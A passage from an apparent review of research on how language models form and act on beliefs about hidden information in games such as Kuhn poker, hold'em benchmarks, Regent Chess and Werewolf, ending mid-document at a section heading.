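The second score is belief–action consistency, the share of actions that are best responses to the stated belief, assuming CFR+ play for the rest of the hand. For example, a player holding a Queen should call if they put the chance that the opponent has a King at 60%, but fold if they put it at 90%. The score doesn't measure whether the belief is accurate, so a model can score well on consistency with inaccurate beliefs or poorly with accurate ones.

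Consistency has to be compared with chance, because random choices are sometimes best responses too. They are best responses half the time in Kuhn poker, but only 12% of the time in Liar's Dice, where players choose from a longer list of bids.

### Beliefs that barely moved

The table gives average belief errors at temperature 0 for models with no memory of earlier hands. "Later decisions" are a player's decisions after the first in a hand. The no-update belief is the set of correct probabilities at the first decision, left unchanged afterward.

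| Model | Stated belief, all decisions | No-update belief, all decisions | Stated belief, later decisions | No-update belief, later decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.250 | 0.175 | 0.420 | 0.491 |
| OLMo | 0.283 | 0.180 | 0.423 | 0.419 |
| Mistral | 0.288 | 0.167 | 0.428 | 0.417 |

Over all decisions, every model did worse than a belief that never changes. This comparison favors the unchanging belief, which by construction has no error at the first decision, even when the opponent has already moved and the correct probabilities reflect that move. In Kuhn poker, about 40,000 of Qwen's 44,000 decisions were first decisions.

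The models also did poorly on the later decisions, which are a fairer test. OLMo and Mistral were about as far from the right answer as if they had ignored everything since their first decision, and Qwen was only somewhat closer. In Kuhn poker, Qwen did keep its old belief. When it passed with a Jack and the opponent then bet, it still gave even odds that the opponent held a King or a Queen. It should have been certain of a King, because an equilibrium opponent bets a King here but never a Queen.

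Qwen's actions were best responses to its stated beliefs 53% of the time, against a chance level of 38%. The rate was 43% against 38% for Mistral, and 39% against 36% for OLMo. Some of this agreement is coincidence, since a model that always takes the same action will sometimes match its belief. Kingston and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison, limited to settings where the model's action responded to the situation at more than half of its decisions. In those settings, agreement exceeded chance by 0.19 for Qwen and 0.17 for Mistral, and fell short of it by 0.04 for OLMo. Mistral's figure comes entirely from Kuhn poker and OLMo's entirely from Liar's Dice, so the gap between them may reflect the games more than the models.

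Pooled over the games, the models' actions fitted the equilibrium posterior and their stated beliefs about equally well. Qwen's agreement exceeded chance by 0.19 for the posterior and 0.18 for its own stated belief. If the models had acted on better beliefs than the ones they stated, their actions should have fitted the posterior better.

### The same action with every card

In 38 of the 60 combinations of model, game and opponent, the model faced different situations, and the CFR+ strategy's most probable action differed between them. In 10 of these 38, the model's action never changed with the situation. This was true of OLMo in Kuhn poker and Mistral in Leduc poker, each against all four opponents. OLMo, for example, played a King exactly as it played a Jack. The action always changed with the situation in 8 combinations, and in the other 20 it changed at some decisions but not at others.

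Such play can still score well when judged by the expected chips it loses. In Kuhn poker, 83% of OLMo's actions were within 0.01 chips of the best available against equilibrium play, compared with 78% for Qwen, which did respond to its card. Kuhn poker is forgiving. On the opening move, for example, passing is no worse than betting with any of the three cards if the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy. In Liar's Dice, which is less forgiving, OLMo's share was 45%.

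The constant play also depended heavily on the settings. Including the 8 combinations where the CFR+ strategy never varied, the models' actions were constant in 16 of 46 combinations at temperature 0. At temperature 0.2 the number fell to 5 of 50, and OLMo's constant play in Kuhn poker disappeared. This doesn't prove that OLMo's actions had begun to depend on its card, because a random change of action also breaks the pattern. An earlier version of the prompts nearly reversed the result at temperature 0, with Mistral's actions in Kuhn poker not depending on its card and OLMo's mostly depending on it. The belief errors and consistency scores are more robust findings because they changed much less with temperature.

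Another problem with the consistency score is that the belief and action prompts differ. The belief prompt tells the model to assume an opponent who can't be exploited, and explains how to update in three steps. The action prompt doesn't mention the opponent. A model might state a 90% chance of a King on the assumption that the opponent is an expert, then call because it expects ordinary players to bluff more. That would be sensible, but the test would count it as inconsistent. Kingston and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to repeat the test with matching prompts. They are also running larger models, including reasoning models, which this study left out.

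### Estimating beliefs from inside the model

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu used probes so they did not have to rely only on what models state. Probes are simple formulas trained to predict a fact from the numbers a network computes while processing a prompt. If a linear probe can predict the opponent's card from the numbers computed just before the model chooses its action, those numbers contain information about the card in an easily usable form.

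Three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, played three kinds of game. In repeated two-by-two matrix games, the hidden fact was the opponent's strategy or type. The second game was a larger version of Kuhn poker, with three players, 20 cards and up to three rounds of betting. The third was The Chameleon, in which everyone except one player knows a secret word, each player gives a one-word clue, and the group votes on who was bluffing.

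The probes beat the models' stated answers on four of five hidden facts. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where the researchers had to use a cruder probe. To check that the probes weren't doing the inference themselves, the researchers trained the same kind of formula on the raw facts in the prompt. This formula did nearly as well as the probe at estimating the opponent's strategy, which takes little more than counting past moves. But it did no better than chance at finding the equilibrium or the opponent's type, so the network must have done some of that inference.

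Even so, the comparison gives the probes an advantage. They were trained on hundreds or thousands of games with the answers supplied, while the model answered from one prompt. In the poker games the other players were also LLMs, so a probe could learn their betting patterns, which were not available to the model. This training may explain some of the gap between "internal" and stated beliefs.

Sobotka and colleagues also tested whether beliefs changed by the right amount. Suppose the opponent is one of two types. Type 1 plays A 28% of the time and type 2 plays it 63% of the time. Each time the opponent plays A, the odds in favour of type 2 should rise by a factor of 0.63/0.28 = 2.25, however long the game has lasted. Two As in a row should take a player from even odds to about 84% for type 2. In symbols, if $b_t(z)$ is the probability of type $z$ after round $t$, and $\pi_z(a_t)$ is how often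 that type makes the move just seen,

$$\log\frac{b_t(2)}{b_t(1)} - \log\frac{b_{t-1}(2)}{b_{t-1}(1)} = \log\frac{\pi_2(a_t)}{\pi_1(a_t)}.$$

The researchers measured the correlation between the changes they decoded and the changes this rule requires. It fell to less than half its starting value by round 10 of the matrix games, and after only three turns in the poker and Chameleon games. Llama's updates in the matrix games were about the right size at first, but it increasingly under-reacted to new moves. The opponent's first and latest moves were also easier to decode than those in between. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent could exploit this by behaving well at the start and end and cheating in the middle, but they didn't test such an opponent.

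*Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) covers a related case, a small GPT trained on poker hands with the other players' cards hidden. It reports that a probe could estimate a hand's chance of winning from the network's internal state. That chance depends a great deal on the player's own cards, so the result is weaker evidence of a belief about the opponent.

### From belief to action

To measure how much a model could gain by using its beliefs better, Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best response to each decoded belief in the matrix games and compared its payoff with that of the model's own play. The best response earned more in about 95% of games. That percentage exaggerates the problem, because it includes any game where the model played less than perfectly, even if it gave the better action a probability of 99%. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama's play achieved 34% of the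 possible improvement over random choice, while best responses to its decoded beliefs would have achieved about 97%.

A count of the opponent's past moves gives nearly the same estimate as the probe, so this result doesn't depend on a theory of what happens inside the network. The prompt listed every past move and the payoffs, so the models had the information they needed, but they often chose the wrong action anyway. One cause was a preference for the letter A. Llama often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when it was called A, but much less when it was called B.

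Other experiments suggest that the models made little use of the decoded beliefs. The researchers altered a model's internal numbers to push it towards a different belief about its opponent. In the matrix games, its play shifted in the expected direction in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In poker, the figure for gpt-oss was about 50%. The model may not be using an accurate belief, or it may be acting on a richer representation that the probe only partly captures.

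A model can also play well without identifying its opponent. In one version, the two opponent types differed only in their payoffs, so a player had to solve both games to tell them apart. The probes could not reliably identify the type from Llama's internal state, yet Llama chose the best response 94% of the time. It could have been responding only to the moves it had seen.

Stating the belief doesn't guarantee better play either. When the researchers wrote the decoded beliefs into the prompt, the models' actions changed a lot but their payoffs didn't consistently rise. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave players of Werewolf, a game of secret roles, an outside estimate of who held which role. Kingston and colleagues report that the players' actions matched the estimate's top-ranked target only about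 21% of the time. The other 79% weren't necessarily mistakes, because a good player may have reasons to target someone else.

Sobotka's three open models had to reply with only an action. Newer models that could reason first did better on several tests. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated much more accurate beliefs in almost every game, mostly showed no preference for particular letters, and lost accuracy in their updates more slowly. GPT-5.4 mini, tested without reasoning, had almost no gap between belief and action in two-by-two games, where best responses to its stated beliefs would have improved its payoff in only 8.5% of games. That share rose to 28.1% when it had three actions to choose from.

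### Confident captures in Regent Chess

The matrix games are short and their hidden facts are fixed. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) used a chess variant in which the hidden fact can change during play. In Regent Chess, a player wins by capturing the opponent's piece that holds royal status, which starts with the king. From the fourth turn, each player can secretly transfer that status to another piece, and can do so again 15 moves later. On every turn, the model gave a move and its probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was. The opponent was a fixed program that didn't try to infer the model's beliefs.

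Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had given more than a 50% chance of being royal, but only one of them was. If its probabilities had been accurate, at least 31 should have been. The games came in two separate batches, with no royal pieces among 22 such captures in the first and one among 40 in the second.

Joshi points out that captures are a biased sample, since a piece left open to capture is less likely to be the one the opponent most needs to keep. This makes a low success rate less surprising, but it doesn't justify the model's stated confidence, which should have been lower because the piece was visibly exposed.

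It is much less clear how far the result applies to other models. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 mini showed the same pattern more weakly, but with only 8 to 24 confident captures per setting. In an earlier benchmark, Flash-Lite was by far the worst calibrated of the 15 models tested. When Joshi quadrupled Gemini 3 Flash's token limit, its score changed by nearly as much as scores differed between quite different models.

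A model can make these errors and still win, because capturing the royal piece ends the game whether or not the model had guessed its location. A table of wins and losses therefore wouldn't show them. The 61 wrong captures matter more than the result of the game to someone who plans to let an AI system act alone whenever it reports high confidence.

### Hidden versions of visible games

Comparing a model's results in poker and tic-tac-toe reveals little about the effect of hidden information, because the games differ in so many other ways. A cleaner test would compare two versions of the same game, one with hidden information and one without. In phantom tic-tac-toe, players don't see each other's marks and learn that a square is taken only by trying to use it. Dark Hex hides the opponent's stones in Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board. In fog-of-war chess, players see an enemy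 piece only if one of their own pieces could capture it.

Hiding the opponent's marks changes even tic-tac-toe a great deal. After the first player's opening move, the second player faces nine possible boards instead of one. Suppose the second player then takes a corner and the first player moves again. The two hidden marks could be on any two of the other eight squares, which makes 28 possible boards. Each attempt to place a mark also gives the player information about the board. A player who needs to block a line may not know the line exists.

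The difference in a model's win rate between the open and hidden versions of a game would still be misleading, because the best possible result changes too. The first player can always win Hex with perfect play, but may not be able to guarantee a win when the opponent's stones are hidden. In Kaggle's Game Arena, the first player won 61.6% of 2,424 games of Dark Hex. To isolate the effect of hidden information on the model, researchers would have to compare its results with those of the best play in each version.

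Kingston and colleagues found it hard to design a Dark Hex test that requires a model to infer hidden information. On their 2 × 2 board, the CFR+ strategy favoured the same action in every informative setting, so a model could match it without inferring anything. On a 3 × 3 board, the first player can force a win despite the hidden stones. The researchers describe finding a board that is both interesting and exactly solvable as an open problem.

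Chess offers another route, since very strong opponents exist for both ordinary and fog-of-war chess. Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, present Obscuro, a program that beats the best human players at fog-of-war chess. They note that the game requires the same kind of calculation as ordinary chess, along with reasoning about how to gather information, what the opponent knows, and what each move signals.

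A chess comparison would need a third condition, because a model might do badly when pieces are hidden only because it lost track of moves it had seen. ChessArena's blindfold mode, which gives only the moves so far, tests for that. In 2025, Liu and colleagues asked models to write out the position in this mode. The models did very badly, and many answers had the wrong number of turns. A model that can't reconstruct a fully known position is very unlikely to keep track of several possible ones.

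The software for such comparisons already exists. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (2024) tests search programs on dark chess, phantom tic-tac-toe and Dark Hex, all of which are in OpenSpiel, the library behind GTBench. But GTBench includes only the open version of tic-tac-toe. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the current Game Arena suite, which includes Dark Hex but not Hex, and chess but not dark chess.

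Game Arena does show that models with similar overall ratings can have different strengths. In its first release under the new system, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were almost level. Opus 5 won their match-ups in the board games other than chess, while Sol won at bargaining and took 118 of their 200 poker matches. However, Opus 5 used 1.7 to 2.9 times as many reasoning tokens per turn as Sol in the board games it won, and Sol used more than twice as many as Opus 5 in poker and bargaining. Plomecka and colleagues did not hold the amount of reasoning equal, so the split may be due only to these differences rather than to Sol handling hidden information better.

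## Poker and social deduction against strong opponents

Full-size poker is a much harder test than Kuhn or Leduc poker. Researchers often use heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player receives two private cards, and five shared cards then appear in three stages. The players bet before the first stage and after each one, and can bet any amount up to their whole stack of chips. Before the deal, one player puts in a small blind and the other a big blind, which is twice as large. Poker players measure results in big blinds won or lost per hundred hands, or bb/100.

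In early 2026, the best LLMs lost to a near-equilibrium poker program about as fast as the 2018 champion program had. They might lose much more to an opponent who studied their habits, but the benchmark behind these results can't measure that.

### Five thousand hands against a near-equilibrium program

In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) tested LLMs against GTO Wizard AI, a program from the poker-training company where they work. "GTO" stands for "game-theory optimal", the poker term for equilibrium play. The program learned by playing hundreds of millions of hands against itself and computes its strategy during each hand.

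Each LLM played 5,000 hands, with stacks reset to 200 big blinds after every hand. The prompt included a description of the current hand, the legal actions and a statement that the opponent was trying to play an equilibrium strategy. The models had no tools and no record of earlier hands.

Luck can still affect results a lot over 5,000 hands. GPT-5.4 won 29 bb/100 in actual chips in its match, but its official score is a loss of 17.8 bb/100. The official score is adjusted with AIVAT, a method for removing luck from poker results that Neil Burch and colleagues published in 2016.

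AIVAT needs the probability $p$ of each chance outcome and a rough estimate $v$ of what that outcome is worth to the player. The luck in an outcome $e$ is its estimated value minus the average over everything that could have happened:

$$\text{luck}(e) = v(e) - \sum_{e'} p(e')\,v(e').$$

AIVAT then subtracts this luck from the result. In Kuhn poker, suppose the estimates are +1 chip for a King, 0 for a Queen and −1 for a Jack, which average 0. A player who wins one chip with a King gets a corrected score of 0, because a King should win about that much, and a player who wins two chips scores 1. Over many deals the corrections average zero even if the estimates are poor, so they don't favour either player. Better estimates remove more of the noise.

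The benchmark applies this correction to the cards and to GTO Wizard AI's random choices, because it has the exact probabilities for both. It also replaces the result against the program's actual hand with an average over all the hands the program could have held. That average reduced GPT-5.4's result from 29 bb/100 to 5.5. Subtracting 9.6 for lucky cards and 13.8 for opponent actions that happened to favor GPT-5.4 gave −17.8. AIVAT cuts the standard deviation to about a third, so a match needs about a tenth as many hands for the same precision.

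### How much the models lost

The table gives the main scores. The results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 come from *PokerSkill* (2026), which also tested models with a plain prompt against GTO Wizard AI.

| Player | Luck-adjusted score, bb/100 | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high reasoning | −13.2 | ±4.9 |
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −16.0 | ±6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 | ±5.5 |
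| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −17.8 | ±7.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | ±8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | ±4.5 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 | ±13.5 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 | ±15.1 |
| Folds every hand | −64.6 | ±3.3 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | ±25.6 |
| Picks legal actions at random | −284.9 | ±30 |

The main results in Provost and colleagues' paper mix two kinds of error margin. The ±3 for GPT-5.3 is one standard error, but the ±8.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 is a 95% margin, about twice its standard error. If every model is given a 95% margin, the scores don't separate the top five models in the table.

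Folding every hand is a useful baseline. It loses at most 75 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), because the player gives up half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other. The measured loss is a little smaller because the opponent sometimes folds first. GPT-4 lost about twice as much as this baseline, and Grok 4 did no better than folding, within the margin of error.

Provost and colleagues stress how quickly OpenAI's models improved, from −136.2 to −16 bb/100 in under three years. A large part of the gain came from reasoning before each action, which reduced GPT-5.4's losses by about 40 bb/100. Even without reasoning, GPT-5.4 lost less than half as much as GPT-4.

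Provost and colleagues say that strong professionals win about 5 bb/100. GPT-5.3's loss is about three times as large, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the professionals' figure presumably comes from games against other people. The benchmark has no scores for people playing GTO Wizard AI. Slumbot, which won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2018, is a closer comparison. It lost 19.4 bb/100 to GTO Wizard AI over 150,000 hands, about as much as the best LLMs did. An LLM wouldn't necessarily break even against Slumbot, though, because the two may make different mistakes.

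### Misread cards and weak reasoning

Some of the models' mistakes came from misreading their own cards. GPT-5.3 got the suits wrong in about 2% of its hands, usually by treating two cards of different suits as matching, or the reverse. Matching suits make a hand slightly stronger because they can lead to a flush (five cards of one suit).

The models may make this error partly because they confuse the "s" for spades with the "s" for suited. The prompts write the queen of diamonds and nine of spades as "Qd9s", while "Q9s" is the usual poker shorthand for a queen and nine of the same suit. Provost and colleagues print five examples of the error, from GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the second card is a spade in all five.

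These errors can explain only a small part of the losses. Two misread hands in every hundred would account for GPT-5.3's whole loss only if each cost eight big blinds, and matching suits rarely make that much difference. Some models made worse errors. GPT-4 described a board with three fives as having five, and Gemini 3 Pro reported a pair of queens when there was only one queen.

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied the reasoning of older and smaller models in more detail. Eight LLMs played Leduc poker and limit hold'em, in which the bet sizes are fixed. All eight lost to CFR+ in Leduc and, in limit hold'em, to DeepCFR, a related method that uses neural networks. Some of the larger models beat programs that had learned by trial and error without reaching equilibrium.

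The sizes of these wins and losses are unreliable because each pairing played only 100 games. GPT-4o lost a total of 8 chips to CFR+ in Leduc, where a single game can be worth up to 14.

Dai and colleagues found that the models relied on rules of thumb instead of calculating, got facts wrong, and sometimes acted against their own explanations. For example, GPT-4o described a king and a ten as a weak hand that should be folded, although the hand would win about 60% of the time. Qwen2.5-3B correctly argued for folding a ten and a three, but then raised.

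To measure the flaws, Dai and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini score 20 samples of each model's reasoning from 0 to 2, where 2 is a professional standard. In Leduc, o4-mini scored 1.80 for principled reasoning, 1.56 for factual accuracy and 1.85 for consistency between reasoning and action. Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.53, 0.18 and 1.53.

In both games, every model scored higher on consistency than on the other two scales. The "knowing–doing gap" therefore looks like the smallest of the three problems, although the scales may not be comparable. A model can also easily match its action to its argument when it writes the argument just before acting. Kingston and colleagues used a stricter test in their small games by calculating which action followed from the model's stated belief.

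The scores call for some caution because GPT-4.1-mini scored itself as well as other models. It rated its own factual accuracy in Leduc at 1.73, higher than o4-mini's. However, Dai and colleagues report high agreement between its scores and human judgement.

### Value mistakes and frequency mistakes

A player can do well against GTO Wizard AI and still be easy to beat. Provost and colleagues explain this by dividing poker errors into two types. A value mistake is taking an action that equilibrium play never includes and that loses money against a perfect opponent. A frequency mistake is taking an action that equilibrium play sometimes includes, but taking it too often or too rarely.

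In Kuhn poker, calling a bet with the Jack is a value mistake. The Jack can't win, so the call loses two chips when folding would lose one. Calling with every Queen is a frequency mistake, but it doesn't reduce the player's expected winnings until an opponent notices and stops bluffing.

GTO Wizard AI never adjusts to its opponent, so the benchmark measures only mistakes that lose chips against a fixed strategy. GPT-5.3's loss of about 16 big blinds per 100 hands is therefore only a lower bound on its exploitability.

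The models' opening play suggests that frequency mistakes are common. Provost and colleagues charted how each player played every type of starting hand. GTO Wizard AI often split the same hand between two actions, but the LLMs did this much less often. When GPT-5.3 held the big blind and faced a raise, it re-raised only with its very best hands and called with almost everything else. An opponent who noticed could fold most hands whenever GPT-5.3 re-raised, so GPT-5.3 would win little with its best cards.

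This fits what Foster found in matrix games, where models calculated the right mix and then chose a single action. Provost and colleagues also say the models don't seem to consider the range of hands either player could hold. The evidence for this is weaker, because the prompt asked for only a one- or two-sentence explanation, which leaves little room to discuss ranges.

Researchers could measure more of an LLM's exploitability by training an opponent against it, as Timbers and colleagues did with other programs. Cost is an obstacle, because GPT-5.4's 5,000 hands cost $1,915 and took 636 hours of running time, and an opponent that learns by trial and error would normally need far more.

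### Language models against each other

Kaggle's Game Arena instead has the models play one another. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for ten models chosen in February 2026. Each pair played 20,000 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em, or 900,000 in all. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers used every series of deals twice, with the players swapping seats and cards.

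The models could also learn about each other, because they played in series of 100 hands and saw the full record of the series so far, including both players' private cards from every finished hand. Their instructions were to play an equilibrium strategy by default and depart from it to exploit an opponent's habits.

| Model | Kaggle score, bb/100 (95% interval) | Re-raised when facing a raise in the big blind | Score against GTO Wizard AI |
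|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.6 (40 to 54) | 35% | – |
| o3 | 29.7 (22 to 38) | 34% | – |
| Grok 4 | 27.1 (15 to 39) | 57% | −60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6 (12 to 24) | 12% | −22.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.8 (6 to 20) | 16% | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.5 (0 to 12) | 16% | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 (−18 to −2) | 29% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 (−19 to −11) | 6% | −30.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −19.2 (−27 to −10) | 31% | – |
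| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 (−103 to −87) | 18% | – |

GPT-5.2's win rate is about nine times that of strong professionals, but this mostly reflects how weak some of its opponents were. Wins and losses across the ten models sum to zero, and GPT-5 mini, which would have lost less by folding every hand, accounts for about two-thirds of the losses.

Grok 4 came third here but had the worst score against GTO Wizard AI of the three models that took both tests. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute its profit to large wins over weaker opponents. Grok 4 won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Constant re-raising works well against players who respond badly to pressure, but it can lose a lot of money against a program that responds correctly. By contrast, Gemini 3 Pro folded 44% of its big blinds when facing a raise and lost money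 to the other LLMs, but it lost only half as much to GTO Wizard AI as Grok 4 did.

The two tests also differ in stack size, prompts and access to earlier hands, so playing style may not explain the whole reversal. The Kaggle format lets an opponent punish frequency mistakes, which GTO Wizard AI can't do, but those mistakes show up in the results only when the other LLM is good enough to notice and exploit them. The totals don't show how much the models adapted, because every model had the same access to earlier hands.

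*Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) examined what explains models' poker results. Seven models played 50 tournaments of 20 hands each at one table and were scored on nine skills, including bet sizing, bluffing, reading opponents, factual accuracy and mixing. Claude Opus 4.6 won the most chips, 15,730, but came fifth in average skill score. Grok 4 had the highest average and came second in chips.

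Singla and colleagues reasonably conclude that a single ranking hides how the models' abilities differ, but their skill scores are an unreliable alternative. Grok 4 and Claude ranked four places apart, yet their average scores were close, at 0.61 and 0.58. The average also weights every skill equally, although nothing suggests that each skill contributes equally to chips won.

A more basic problem with the mixing score is that it measures how varied a model's actions are at a given betting stage and seat without taking its cards into account. A player who always raised with strong hands and always folded weak ones could get a good score without ever randomising.

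The chip totals are also noisy. Claude's lead is about three times its standard error, so it probably wasn't just luck, but Grok 4's gain of 3,705 chips could be. Singla and colleagues tested whether notes from earlier sessions helped. GPT-5.4 did better with the notes and Kimi K2 did worse, but with ten paired sessions each, neither change was statistically significant.

*GENSTRAT* (2026) compares newer LLMs across a range of strategic games and tests whether they are simply good at recognising poker. The leading models' advantage was larger in games less like Kuhn or Leduc poker, the opposite of what we would expect if they relied on recognising poker, but this relationship disappeared after the researchers accounted for other differences between the games. Compared with their rankings on LMArena, where people vote on chatbots' answers, GPT-6 Astra did better in the games and Claude Fable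 5.1 did worse.

### Werewolf: arguing over hidden roles

Poker players reveal information only through their bets. In social deduction games, which GTBench left out, players can also talk, and some have to lie.

Kaggle's version of Werewolf has eight players. Two are werewolves, who know each other and choose a victim each night. The other six are villagers, including a seer, who learns one player's role each night, and a doctor, who protects one player from attack. During the day everyone discusses what happened and votes on whom to exile. The villagers win by exiling both werewolves, and the werewolves win when as many werewolves as villagers remain.

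The usual rules had a loophole that let the seer announce its role immediately and the doctor protect the seer every night. When Gemini 3 Pro played all eight seats under these rules, the villagers won 73% of 500 games. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues stopped the doctor from protecting itself or the same player two nights in a row, ruled out eliminations on tied votes, and rotated the order of speaking and voting. The villagers' win rate fell to 57%.

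A model's raw win rate depends on its role and teammates, so the main rating compares models' win rates in the same role and gives more weight to roles where the models differ clearly. Across 31,472 games, ratings ranged from 0.1 percentage points for first-placed Gemini 3 Pro to −6.8 for last-placed GPT-5 mini.

The Werewolf ranking is quite different from the poker ranking. Gemini 3 Pro lost money at poker, and Grok 4 came third at poker but seventh of eight at Werewolf. GPT-5.2 did well at both. Skill at inferring hidden cards from bets evidently doesn't guarantee skill at inferring roles from conversation, or the reverse.

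Separating the skills within Werewolf is harder. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tried several simple measures, including how often a model voted for a werewolf. Models differed little on this measure, partly because players tended to agree on a target during discussion and then vote together. A model that votes for a werewolf may have identified it or just followed the group. A model may also vote against its own suspicions to hide what it knows. Survival is no better a measure, since a seer who dies after exposing a werewolf may have won the game for its team.

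Results by role give some clues about how well models infer, as opposed to how well they deceive or persuade. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did badly as the seer, who learns other players' roles without inferring them. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that these models had trouble sharing what they knew without attracting suspicion. A werewolf already knows who the other werewolf is, so its results depend more on deception. But every result also depends on how the other seven models respond, and a lie may succeed only because the listeners are gullible. To isolate inference, researchers could privately ask each model whom it suspects before and after the discussion, much as Kingston and colleagues asked for beliefs about hidden cards.

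Kelly presents Werewolf as a safe way to test how well models deceive and detect manipulation. The Kaggle games had no human players, so they can test this only between language models, and people may be harder or easier to fool.

### MindGames: four games and many forfeits

A 2025 NeurIPS competition used several games that require different combinations of skills. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports that 944 agents from 76 teams played 29,571 games. Many of the agents consisted of a model with added memory, structured prompts or the ability to run code.

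In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide troops between battlefields, and the player who wins more battlefields wins the round. They have to predict each other's choices but can't talk. In Codenames, one player gives a one-word clue, and a teammate has to guess which words on the board it refers to. This requires language and inference but no deception within a team. A three-player version of the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma adds promises that players can break. Secret Mafia, a six-player relative of Werewolf, combines inference, persuasion and lying.

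Comparing the same agent across the games could show where it struggles. An agent that did well at Codenames and badly at Secret Mafia, for example, might have trouble with deception rather than language. But rule-breaking made some of the rankings hard to interpret. A few agents made so many invalid moves in Secret Mafia that others could rise in the rankings by outlasting them, without deceiving anyone or identifying the mafia. Codenames was much less affected, and the organisers consider the rankings in Colonel Blotto and the Prisoner's Dilemma relatively clear.

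The organisers have since released a fixed set of agents with low error rates, so that researchers can test new agents with fewer forfeits. These agents all come from the division for open models with fewer than 9 billion parameters, so beating them would be weak evidence of how a frontier model plays against strong opponents.

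## The same game described differently

The earlier tests mostly used one description of each game. A player who understands a game should play it the same way when only the description changes. Most models passed a test of this in which Rada and Lisý disguised tic-tac-toe as other games. But in matrix games, researchers have greatly changed models' choices by altering the size of the payoffs, the story around them or even the layout of an instruction.

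Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, give a formal definition of a change in description that preserves the payoffs. Suppose $u_i(a_1,a_2)$ is what player $i$ earns when the players choose actions $a_1$ and $a_2$. A new description $f$ may rename these actions $\ell_1(a_1)$ and $\ell_2(a_2)$, but it has to keep every payoff:

$$u_i^f(\ell_1(a_1),\ell_2(a_2)) = u_i(a_1,a_2).$$

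If a player cares only about the payoffs, describing the same game differently should not change its choices, except for what they are called. Most changes to a prompt could reasonably affect behaviour by some unknown amount, but here the expected change is exactly zero, so researchers only have to measure the actual change.

### Why larger payoffs leave the equilibrium alone

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number changes the payoffs but not the optimal strategy. If the prizes in the heads-and-tails game rise from 2 and 1 to 20 and 10, Row should show heads with the probability that solves $20p = 10(1-p)$, which is still 1/3. The value of the game rises from 2/3 to 20/3.

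The same holds in any matrix game. Suppose a player expects the opponent to choose action $j$ with probability $q_j$, and each payoff $u(i,j)$ becomes $a\,u(i,j)+b$, where $a$ is positive. The average payoff from action $i$ becomes

$$\sum_j q_j\,[a\,u(i,j)+b] = a\sum_j q_j\,u(i,j) + b.$$

Every action's average payoff goes through the same change, so the best action is still the best. Best responses and equilibria therefore stay the same. A negative $a$ would turn the best action into the worst.

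This assumes that the payoffs measure everything the player cares about. If they are sums of money, and a second million matters less to the player than the first, larger stakes could change the right mix of heads and tails. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection stays dominant as long as the payoffs stay in the same order.

Players who make mistakes could also make fewer of them as the stakes rise. One common model, the logit response, gives the better of two actions the probability $e^{\lambda d}/(1+e^{\lambda d})$, where $d$ is the difference in payoff and $\lambda$ is the player's sensitivity to it. With $\lambda = 1$, a player picks the better action barely more than half the time when it earns 0.01 more, 73% of the time when it earns 1 more, and over 99.9% of the time when it earns 10 more.

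### Telling a shift from noise

Two batches of replies to the same prompt usually differ by chance. If a model cooperates about half the time and researchers collect 50 replies to each of two prompts, the difference between the rates has a margin of error of about ±20 percentage points. Narrowing it to ±5 points takes about 770 replies per prompt. Ten rounds of a repeated game provide less information than ten separate replies because one early defection can set off several more, so it is safest to treat each whole game as one observation. At temperature 0, repeating a prompt adds no information, so researchers have to vary the deals or the wording instead.

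A paired design, in which the model faces both descriptions with the same cards or random seeds, needs less data because differences between deals largely cancel out. Kingston and colleagues did this with their three small open models by replaying hands from the main experiment. They also compared ordinary runs with each other to see how much a model's choices differ when the description stays the same. For one pair of runs in Kuhn poker, this difference reached 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a shift of 0.08 in that game would be weak evidence that the description had an effect.

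A shift of zero isn't always a good sign either. Multiplying the payoffs in Kuhn poker didn't change OLMo's play, but at temperature 0 OLMo played every card the same way, so it may have been stable only because it ignored the game. Mistral's play also stayed the same, which is better evidence of consistency because its actions did depend on its card.

### Labels and order

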